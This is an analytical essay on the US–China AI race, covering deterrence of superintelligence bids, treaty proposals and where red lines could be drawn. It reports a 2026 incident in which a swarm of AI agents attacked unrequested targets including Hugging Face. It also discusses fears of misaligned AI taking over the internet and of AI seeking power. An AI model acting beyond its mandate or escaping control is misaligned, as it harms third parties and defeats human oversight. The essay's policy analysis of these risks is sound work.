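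Other signs suggest that the United States is racing to build the most capable system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But it also notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government that thinks it is in a race for superintelligence. American policy reflects both the view that power comes from adopting AI across the economy and the view that it comes from having the most capable system.

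### Whether Beijing seeks superintelligence

China's enthusiasm for adopting AI would not be reassuring if it were also secretly racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who work in international relations and philosophy, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind that story comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if the US government believes it.

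The official documents mostly support this judgement. None of the AI Plus targets concerns AGI or superintelligence. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent Everything* traces the policy to a 2017 plan in which Beijing aimed to become a global leader in AI by 2030, but a country could lead in AI, in the usual sense, without building either.

The State Council's silence about a bid for superintelligence is weak evidence that China isn't planning one, since a government is unlikely to announce a secret bid in a circular to the provinces. Its support for open-source AI is stronger evidence. The council wants Chinese models, tools and datasets to be open to the world, while a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would have reason to keep its best work to itself. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because Beijing could let companies publish today's models and close off later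 ones.

AI Plus also supports work that a bid for superintelligence would need. China's State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, better basic models, and freedom for leading researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". It also wants AI to speed up scientific discovery and help maintain national security. A country that did all this to improve its factories would be much better equipped to bid for superintelligence if it later decided to.

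Some Chinese companies have been more open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention early that year, says its aim is AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

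A company can announce such a goal without its government adopting it, as American companies have done. But that might not reassure a rival. If Alibaba came close to building what Wu described, the United States would have the same reason to be alarmed whether the company or the Chinese government had started the project, and Beijing could take control of it at any point. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the Chinese government has made adoption its public priority and has not publicly committed itself to a superintelligence bid, while at least one large Chinese company says it wants to build superintelligence.

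That could change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Restraint based on a theory about where power comes from lasts only while people believe the theory, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

### If AI automates research

Critics of the diffusion view mostly accept its account of history. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, AI could work on inventing better versions of itself. If such an intelligence recursion began, the early years of slow adoption would be a poor guide to what came next.

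Rendall and colleagues describe how this could spread beyond software. AI could improve AI programs, then chip designs, then the factories that make the chips, with each improvement speeding up the others. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if companies keep scaling AI up. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the question was largely about laboratories, factories and supply chains, where AI researchers have no special expertise.

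Fast research could prove the diffusion view wrong in two ways. First, in reviewing Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own diffusion by copying itself. In Ding's theory, a country needs many engineers to fit the technology to each business. If AI agents could do that job, any country with enough compute could have the engineers at once, and America's advantage in training people would be worth much less.

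Second, an enormous advantage might not need to spread very far. A state that wanted new weapons would have to change its laboratories, arms factories and army, but not its hairdressers or law firms. With the made-up numbers above, too, a large enough boost to a small share of the economy outweighs a modest boost to all of it.

Sceptics answer that even this small share moves slowly. Rendall and colleagues report the view of James Fearon and Paul Scharre that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything. If an AI designed a perfect submarine detector in an afternoon, its owner would still need years to build and test it. This is a good reply for submarines and chip plants, but it is weaker for hacking, where the finished product is code and needs no factory.

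The two views differ over how much AI will shorten the delay between a design and its widespread use. If AI makes research several times faster, but new drones, drugs and machine tools still take as long as before to get from a working design to large-scale use, Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about what matters, and a lead in the laboratory would rarely be worth a war. If the delay shrank from years to months across several physical industries, they would be wrong, and a short lead could become the kind of advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Faster progress on tests of AI models wouldn't settle the question, because it is consistent with both views.

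An earlier sign might come from ordinary firms. At present, a business with no engineers should get less from AI than a similar one with many. If that gap closed because AI agents could install themselves and reorganise the work, Ding's skill infrastructure would have stopped mattering, probably before anyone fielded a new weapon. A government can watch for this in its own economy, whereas a rival's delay in producing weapons is harder to observe, and the rival might already have the weapons by the time the delay had visibly shortened.

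## The cases for winning the race and for stopping it by treaty

On the diffusion view, a superintelligence bid is hardly worth deterring. Two other groups think superintelligence matters far more, but they also reject the division Hendrycks and colleagues propose. One wants the United States to build the most capable AI before China does. The other wants governments to ban superintelligence by treaty and check that everyone complies.

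### Winning the race

The first group sees the contest as one over who has the most capable AI, with chips, weapons and commerce mainly as ways of winning it. In November 2024 a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a Manhattan-style AGI programme in which private companies would do much of the work. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre firms, and the Pentagon would give the industry's orders national priority. The Commission's goal was AGI, so whether it was proposing a superintelligence bid depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

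Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument that June. Rendall and colleagues, who disagree with him, report that he feared superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently, and so wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. He also thought a lead would make superintelligence safer, because a country only weeks ahead of its rival would risk losing its lead if it stopped to check its work. With a "healthy lead", it could spend some of that time on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The United States could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

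People who want to win the race argue that American restraint would change who builds superintelligence but wouldn't prevent it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that any rushed project has a 20% chance of escaping its makers' control, and that China will go ahead whatever the United States does. If the United States stops, the 20% chance remains, and there is an 80% chance that Beijing ends up with a superintelligence that obeys it. They think stopping makes sense only if it makes China much more likely to stop too, and they don't expect that.

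Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a political version of the argument. It thinks the countries where companies first build the most capable systems will shape the rules for everyone, and that the responsibility for shaping them belongs with elected governments. In its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to establish global military dominance. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead. His central point was access to advanced chips (Chhabra 2025).

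Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues for a faster race on grounds that don't depend on who wins. In her contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she says the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got. A faster, more transparent race could shorten that period and give states similar expectations. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, but two governments that each thought the winner would dominate the other would have good reason to hide their progress.

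The Trump administration talks about winning but makes little use of Aschenbrenner's argument about safety. In 2025 it announced that it was pursuing "global AI dominance" and would remove regulations that stood in the way. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but offered no specifics. The next day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*, he called the campaign for guardrails a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and Vice-President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

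It isn't clear from these remarks what Trump means by winning. He may mean superintelligence, but he was also defending datacentres, and he called the industry a "Golden Goose". If he mostly means selling more AI than China does, Hendrycks and colleagues would permit that competition.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep the lead and slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes two developments that convinced him. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents also attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless, because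 researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as Anthropic has already committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would remove the legal obstacles. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Meanwhile, the United States would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and act against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

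Amodei followed this with a second essay containing principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one of them, a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Such self-improvement sounds much like the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter, though Amodei would rely on law to prevent it and they would rely on the threat of sabotage. An American law wouldn't bind China, so Amodei still needs either the chip controls or an agreement.

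The best objection to all these positions is a dilemma in Bauschard (2026), *The Race to What?*. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also count. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. An AI that is safely under control may therefore be too weak to decide the contest.

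Someone who wants to win can reply that at some intermediate level, AI may be decisive while careful makers can still control it, and that a lead would let them be careful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some evidence that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Giving up compute may also reduce capability less than it seems, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If a step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its compute would lose only about 0.3 of a step, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3.

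This supports a modest slowdown but not an American halt, during which Chinese companies could catch up and then carry on at their own speed. It also doesn't mean Washington would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war before the United States had finished.

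### Banning superintelligence by treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. People with very different politics can evidently agree on a prohibition in principle, although agreeing to a treaty with inspectors would be harder than signing a two-line statement.

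The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members would track AI chips and check how owners use them. People could keep using existing AI.

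The MIRI team acknowledges that its agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. The agreement would also open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though the team thinks the present course opens more. The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, and offers the draft as an end goal to be reached in stages.

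Such a treaty would shut down much of the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave open. A company couldn't train a model above the limit even to sell better accounting software, and an army couldn't do so even to build better drones. Supporters of a ban accept this because they think a threat of sabotage stops only the last step towards superintelligence. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, companies would go on building bigger datacentres and better algorithms until a state judged that a rival was about to take that step. By then several companies might be close to it, and everyone would still have a motive to race, so a state that had wrecked one project would soon have to worry about another.

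In the made-up example above, American restraint achieved little because China carried on. A treaty is meant to make China stop as well. If China verifiably did so, neither country would run the 20% risk or have to live under the other's superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues argue in detail that racing is dangerous even for the leading country, though they don't endorse a ban. They begin with the possibility that intelligence recursion will quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. If leaders believe the first country to get there could dominate the rest, even a government that would rather not race may feel it has to. They think such a race exposes both countries to three risks.

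The first risk of racing is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, so anyone who thinks finishing second would be a catastrophe has reason to be wary of a race.

The second risk is war, which Rendall and colleagues think a race could cause. The race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. AI is also hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. Finally, a state that saw the balance of power moving against it might attack while it still could.

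Rendall and colleagues treat this last danger as uncertain. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble would be especially likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

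James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the underlying fear is mistaken because AGI won't make a disarming first strike reliable. In his view, the attacker could never test it properly, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that a leader who believed such a strike was coming might attack anyway. Fearon's argument would do a good deal to calm the race if leaders accepted it, but unless they did, his being right would make little difference to the risk of war.

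The third risk is that people lose control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI can be built faster without regard for safety, so a race would favour whoever took the least care. A race would also leave less time and money for alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. One reckless project might be enough to cause a loss of control, however careful the others were. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Forecasts like that make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe worry, though they aren't strong evidence of what will happen.

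These risks make each other worse. The more a country fears losing, the more risk of losing control it will accept, and the more its project will alarm its rival. Together they are a strong case against racing, but they don't show that a ban would work. The best objection to a ban comes partly from Rendall and colleagues themselves, who ask whether anyone could verify one and whether states would accept the monitoring it required. Even if states did, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets.

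The MIRI draft addresses this objection, since it would ban the research as well as the big training runs. Supporters of a ban can add that it only has to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which is why the Statement sets a condition for lifting the prohibition. This is a good answer if better algorithms come slowly. But inspectors can find a large datacentre much more easily than a better algorithm in a researcher's notebook, and the longer the ban lasted, the more it would depend on stopping research, which is the hardest part to enforce.

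Rendall and colleagues prefer to begin with a less ambitious step, sharing alignment research. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research requires no inspectors and would help even if a ban never came, but it wouldn't stop anyone from racing.

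China would also have to want a treaty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't sign one that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. The MIRI draft might be more acceptable to Beijing than Amodei's plan because it gives up the American lead, though that would also make it very hard to get approved in Washington. Amodei wants to preserve the lead, which would be hard for China to accept. The Toda Peace Institute has a different objection to his coalition of democracies, which is that an AI-designed biological weapon or a catastrophic loss of control would threaten people outside the coalition as much as those inside it.

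The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The researchers vary the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is what Amodei fears from China. In the model, that scenario ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would do it more harm, but not when its chip supply is cut. The model leaves out most of politics, but if it is roughly right, showing Beijing what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack might do more for a treaty than another round of export controls.

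### What the views disagree about

Some of these disagreements concern values, such as how much danger people should accept to keep the Chinese Communist Party from dominating the world. No evidence about AI would settle those. But people who want to deter superintelligence, win the race to it, ban it or concentrate on adoption also disagree about several questions of fact:

1. Is there a recognisable point at which ordinary AI progress becomes a superintelligence bid? Deterrence needs one, because a state can't avoid crossing a line it can't identify. The MIRI team would draw its line much earlier, at the scale of training. Aschenbrenner had no need of a line, since he wanted the United States to go ahead.

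2. Have the leading AI companies already started such a bid? If they have, then either nobody has been trying to deter them or deterrence isn't working. Some companies have paused parts of their work and some of their own employees have called for limits, so even people inside the industry disagree about how close it is.

3. Could a state see a rival's bid, and could it do anything in time? Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a treaty both need to detect cheating. Deterrence also requires sabotage that works without starting a war. If neither is possible, the argument for getting there first becomes considerably stronger, and so does the argument for attacking early.

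4. Would a state that was losing the competition in chips, weapons and commerce gamble on superintelligence to recover? Hendrycks and colleagues assume that such losses are bearable. If they aren't, every American success in the permitted competition gives China another reason to make a bid. On the diffusion view the temptation should be weaker, as long as the losing government also believes that view.

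5. Could one country come to dominate others with AI that falls well short of superintelligence? Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state would remain safe from invasion even against a rival with a massive conventional advantage. If a country could be subdued in other ways, deterring superintelligence would leave out one of the dangers it is supposed to prevent.

6. When rivals agree to limit one kind of weapon, does the competition slow down or move somewhere else? A treaty that capped training runs might send the money into better algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues want something similar to happen, with effort moving from superintelligence into drones and chip plants, and they need it to stay there.

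7. Can Washington and Beijing keep any bargain about AI while they compete over nearly everything else? The two governments have begun to talk. A treaty would demand the most from those talks, but deterrence needs them too, because each side has to know what the other would treat as a reason to attack.

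## Where ordinary AI progress ends and a superintelligence bid begins

A government that threatens to sabotage superintelligence bids has to give its rivals some idea of what it counts as a bid, or they won't know what to avoid. Nuclear powers had less difficulty with this because a state could build missiles, test them and deploy them on submarines, and everybody understood that firing one at a rival was a different kind of act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI development has no such unmistakable event. If American AI gets a little better every month, China has no clear point at which to act.

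They call this a "salami slicing problem". The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and dips his feet. Nobody objects, so he stands up. Then he wades deeper and deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No single step is worth a fight. The tactic works wherever there is no clear line between the forbidden act and permitted ones.

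### What a deterrent needs

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes a checklist from the academic literature on deterrence and applies it to Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. One state, the deterrer, wants to prevent some unwanted action by another. It draws a red line and threatens to respond if the other state crosses it. Over Taiwan, for example, the unwanted action is a Chinese invasion and the implicit red line is the start of a large attack. Deterrence succeeds if:

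1. the other state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterrer can monitor the line;
3. the deterrer can communicate the line clearly;
4. the deterrer is credibly able to carry out its threat;
5. the deterrer is credibly willing to carry it out;
6. the threatened cost outweighs whatever the other state might gain;
7. the other state is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

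MIRI thinks the scheme's biggest problem is with red lines. A state's ability to monitor a red line depends on its spies and inspectors, but the first and third conditions concern the line itself and can be checked on paper.

If the rivalry is to be confined to economic and military competition, states must be able to compete over chips, weapons and commerce without crossing the line. MIRI had no reason to include this condition in its list, since it would rather use deterrence to forestall advanced AI altogether. But a line that no superintelligence bid can evade is of little use to Hendrycks and colleagues if ordinary business also crosses it.

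### Fully autonomous AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, in which AIs engineer the next generation of AI by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is a real break from research that AI only assists. They write that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this.

A little arithmetic shows what is right about this. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work of AI research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as before. At 50% automation it goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. The last few percent matter more than all the rest, and only full automation removes the human bottleneck completely. (In practice experiments also need compute, so the real speed-up would be smaller.)

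A company could get round the line by keeping 1% of the work for people. By the same arithmetic, its research might then move a hundred times as fast as before without being fully autonomous. It could get there in small steps, giving AI the coding, then the choice of experiments, then the reading of results, while a person still approved whatever the AI proposed. Delaney, too, calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line. The first condition on the checklist therefore fails unless the deterrer also objects to nearly autonomous research and specifies how close to full autonomy is too close.

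Schelling thought limits hold best when they are simple and all-or-nothing. With poison gas, for example, "no gas" is much easier to agree on than "some gas". The equivalent for AI would be a limit of no AI in AI research, but companies have long used it there. A limit on "fully autonomous" AI research is at the opposite end of the scale, since it permits any amount of automation short of full autonomy.

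The line also comes late. MIRI calls the deployment of AIs capable of recursion the last possible point at which to react. It worries that acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, are a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja read David Abecassis, who wrote the essay for MIRI, as saying that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections prove wrong, they say, the transparency measures they propose would help states commit to earlier lines. MIRI had already called this sort of reasoning circular, because a state would need transparency to monitor a line but would have to enforce that line to get the transparency.

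Communicating the line should be easier, since both governments have some notion of the danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2025 version of China's official AI safety framework warns of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. But a rival that waited for such a leap would be responding after a recursion had already worked.

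### Whether the line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja's second reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Law also works with deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Tax law mostly avoids them, which Hendrycks and Khoja think makes it particularly fragile. But they don't want the line to be arbitrarily vague, and they reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term is too empty to shape anyone's expectations.

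Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Schelling made much the same point about salami tactics, arguing that a state with a reputation for occasionally overreacting leaves fewer tempting loopholes.

These examples show that vagueness can deter, but a pilot over Estonia knows he has crossed a border, and a hacker inside the American power grid knows he is attacking it. They are unsure only about the response. By contrast, a company training a better coding model is doing something legal and profitable that it also did last year, and it may not know that it has done anything that would provoke a response.

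Vagueness can also reduce the competition that the scheme is supposed to permit. If American companies don't know where China's line is, they can hold back on ordinary AI to be safe, or they can ignore the line, in which case it deters nothing. A NATO country loses nothing when Russian pilots stay well back from its border, but the United States and China would both lose a good deal by staying well back from a line somewhere in the middle of their software industries.

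Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing dialogue to clear up much of this. In the worst case, they say, a state would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. Delaney also thinks gradual escalation could make this clear. But the victim can learn this only if it knows who sabotaged it and why, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue elsewhere in their essay that their scheme works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. An anonymous attack might well make a superintelligence bid less attractive, but nobody would learn from it which part of the work to stop.

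### Why the same models and chips serve everyone

A state might do better to draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make autonomous research possible. MIRI objects that AI's abilities advance together. A company can get closer to automating research without aiming to, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at developing AI.

Companies train one large model on a great deal of text and code, then train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check. The same model can therefore be used for commercial, military and AI research work. Much of AI research consists of writing software, running it and working out why it failed, which commercial customers also pay for. A model that can find a bug in a bank's program can look for a weakness in an enemy's, and armies and companies both want help with logistics.

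The chips are just as general, because they do much the same calculations whether the model is drafting an invoice or designing its successor. A company can therefore switch from permitted to forbidden work just by changing the model's instructions. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a datacentre runs 100,000 copies of a model for paying customers. Its owner could switch 10,000 of them to AI research overnight without buying more chips or training a new model.

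A state that wants to forbid the research can ban only that use of the model, but its rival can change how it uses the model in minutes. Banning the model and the chips would also block most of the commerce and military modernisation that depend on them.

### A limit on training compute

A threshold for training compute is the easiest line to communicate. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of calculations, and the two governments could set a maximum for every company. The limit would cover any attempt to reach superintelligence just by training a much bigger model.

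A limit on training compute would not cover 10,000 copies of a finished model doing research in a datacentre, because running them is not training. It would also not account for better algorithms. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a company could stay within the limit and build what would once have taken eight times as much compute. The limit would also not cover what a model later gained from better tools, or from further small rounds of training unless the rules counted those too.

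A company could approach the threshold openly by making each training run slightly larger, then keep improving its models after reaching it. It could also split the work among several runs and dispute whether they count as one. Delaney describes how the United States could slowly add chips and enlarge its training runs so that no single increase prompts China to intervene.

MIRI would draw the line earlier still, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large datacentres. Both are hard to evade and comparatively easy to detect, so they do well on the first three conditions of the checklist but badly on the extra one. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to build more chip plants, and a new plant could itself cross a line drawn at chip fabrication. MIRI concedes that such a line would delay other benefits of AI.

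### A measured capability

Forbidding dangerous abilities, regardless of the chips used, might seem more sensible. The appendix to Hendrycks and colleagues' paper lists "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research. A limit based on tests for such abilities would cover a dangerous model however little it cost to build.

But developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, as MIRI points out, so a company could cross the line without meaning to. Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Models can improve considerably after testing, through further training or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A company that wanted to approach the line unnoticed could test the model without scaffolding and add it later.

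The two best-known measures of general AI progress don't show a sudden jump in overall ability, which would at least give governments an obvious place to draw the line.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon has risen very fast, but it seems to be doubling steadily, and month-long tasks would be one more point on the same curve.

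The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The best model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, though the figures differ slightly between editions of Epoch's tables. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. This acceleration doesn't mark any particular model as dangerous. If a recursion of AI improving AI began with a similar acceleration, a rival relying on the index might need many months to distinguish it from noise.

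Governments could still set a threshold on a continuous scale, as they do with speed limits. A speed limit works because drivers and police can both measure speed. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they become unreliable at about the point where a government might want to use them. Nobody knows what score on Epoch's index would correspond to autonomous research.

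### How long there might be to agree

Suppose Washington and Beijing nevertheless drew the line at tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to get there from 16 hours (log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4).

Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's January figures imply 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) both give about four months, although the UK figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR evaluated the 16-hour model in March 2026, so doublings can be counted from that month.

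| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | about 13.5 months | spring 2027 |
| 7 months | about 24 months | March 2028 |

By late November 2026, eight of those months had passed. Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's own short record of the meeting added little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). About two months remained to agree on a threshold on the fastest trend, five or six on the four-month trend, and about sixteen on the slowest.

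Unofficial talks suggest how slow such negotiations can be. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on US–China AI relations, reports that the university and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, about one every six months. Each side has published three reports on what AI terms mean. At that pace, the fastest trend would probably be over before the next meeting, and the slowest would leave time for two or three. Officials can meet more often than scholars, but they would also be negotiating something much harder than definitions.

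These dates are rough. Sixteen hours was a lower bound, and if the true figure was 32, every date comes one doubling time sooner. But *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) made a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a doubling time of 89 days may be slightly too short. A model that fails half its month-long tasks is also some way from running a laboratory by itself. Still, if horizons double every four months, negotiators who took a year to agree on a threshold would finish with models able to do tasks eight times as long as when they started. They would have to set the threshold well beyond the best current model, at a level nobody yet knows how to measure.

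### A declared aim

Governments could rely on what companies and officials say they are trying to do instead of measuring anything. This would catch an openly announced bid at the start, long before it needed a large datacentre.

By that standard, several candidates already exist. Meta has its Superintelligence Labs, and Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. jacquesthibs adds that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". An alarmed American official could take Zhipu's phrase as an announcement of recursive self-improvement, but it might mean something much more modest, such as a model that writes its own practice problems.

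The speakers may not think they are announcing anything dramatic. Chan (2026) says in *China is scared of AI* that companies in both countries are working on recursive self-improvement, but that Chinese companies, which are short of compute, think takeoff is a long way off. American technology leaders think it may be close. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

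Even the terms are unreliable, as Washington's new use of "super intelligence" shows. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of what translates as an "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers read the phrase more loosely, as "intelligence burst".

A threshold based on declared aims is also the easiest to evade, since a company can call its superintelligence project a coding assistant. If a state punished its rival's companies for saying they were pursuing superintelligence, some would soon learn to keep quiet, and those still saying it would be boasting to attract investors. The state would then lose a useful source of information about its rival.

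### A lead over rivals

Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the gap between American and Chinese AI. If so, the size of that gap might be a better dividing line between ordinary progress and a superintelligence bid than anything one state does alone. A limit on the gap would cover any kind of breakthrough, including one that used little compute.

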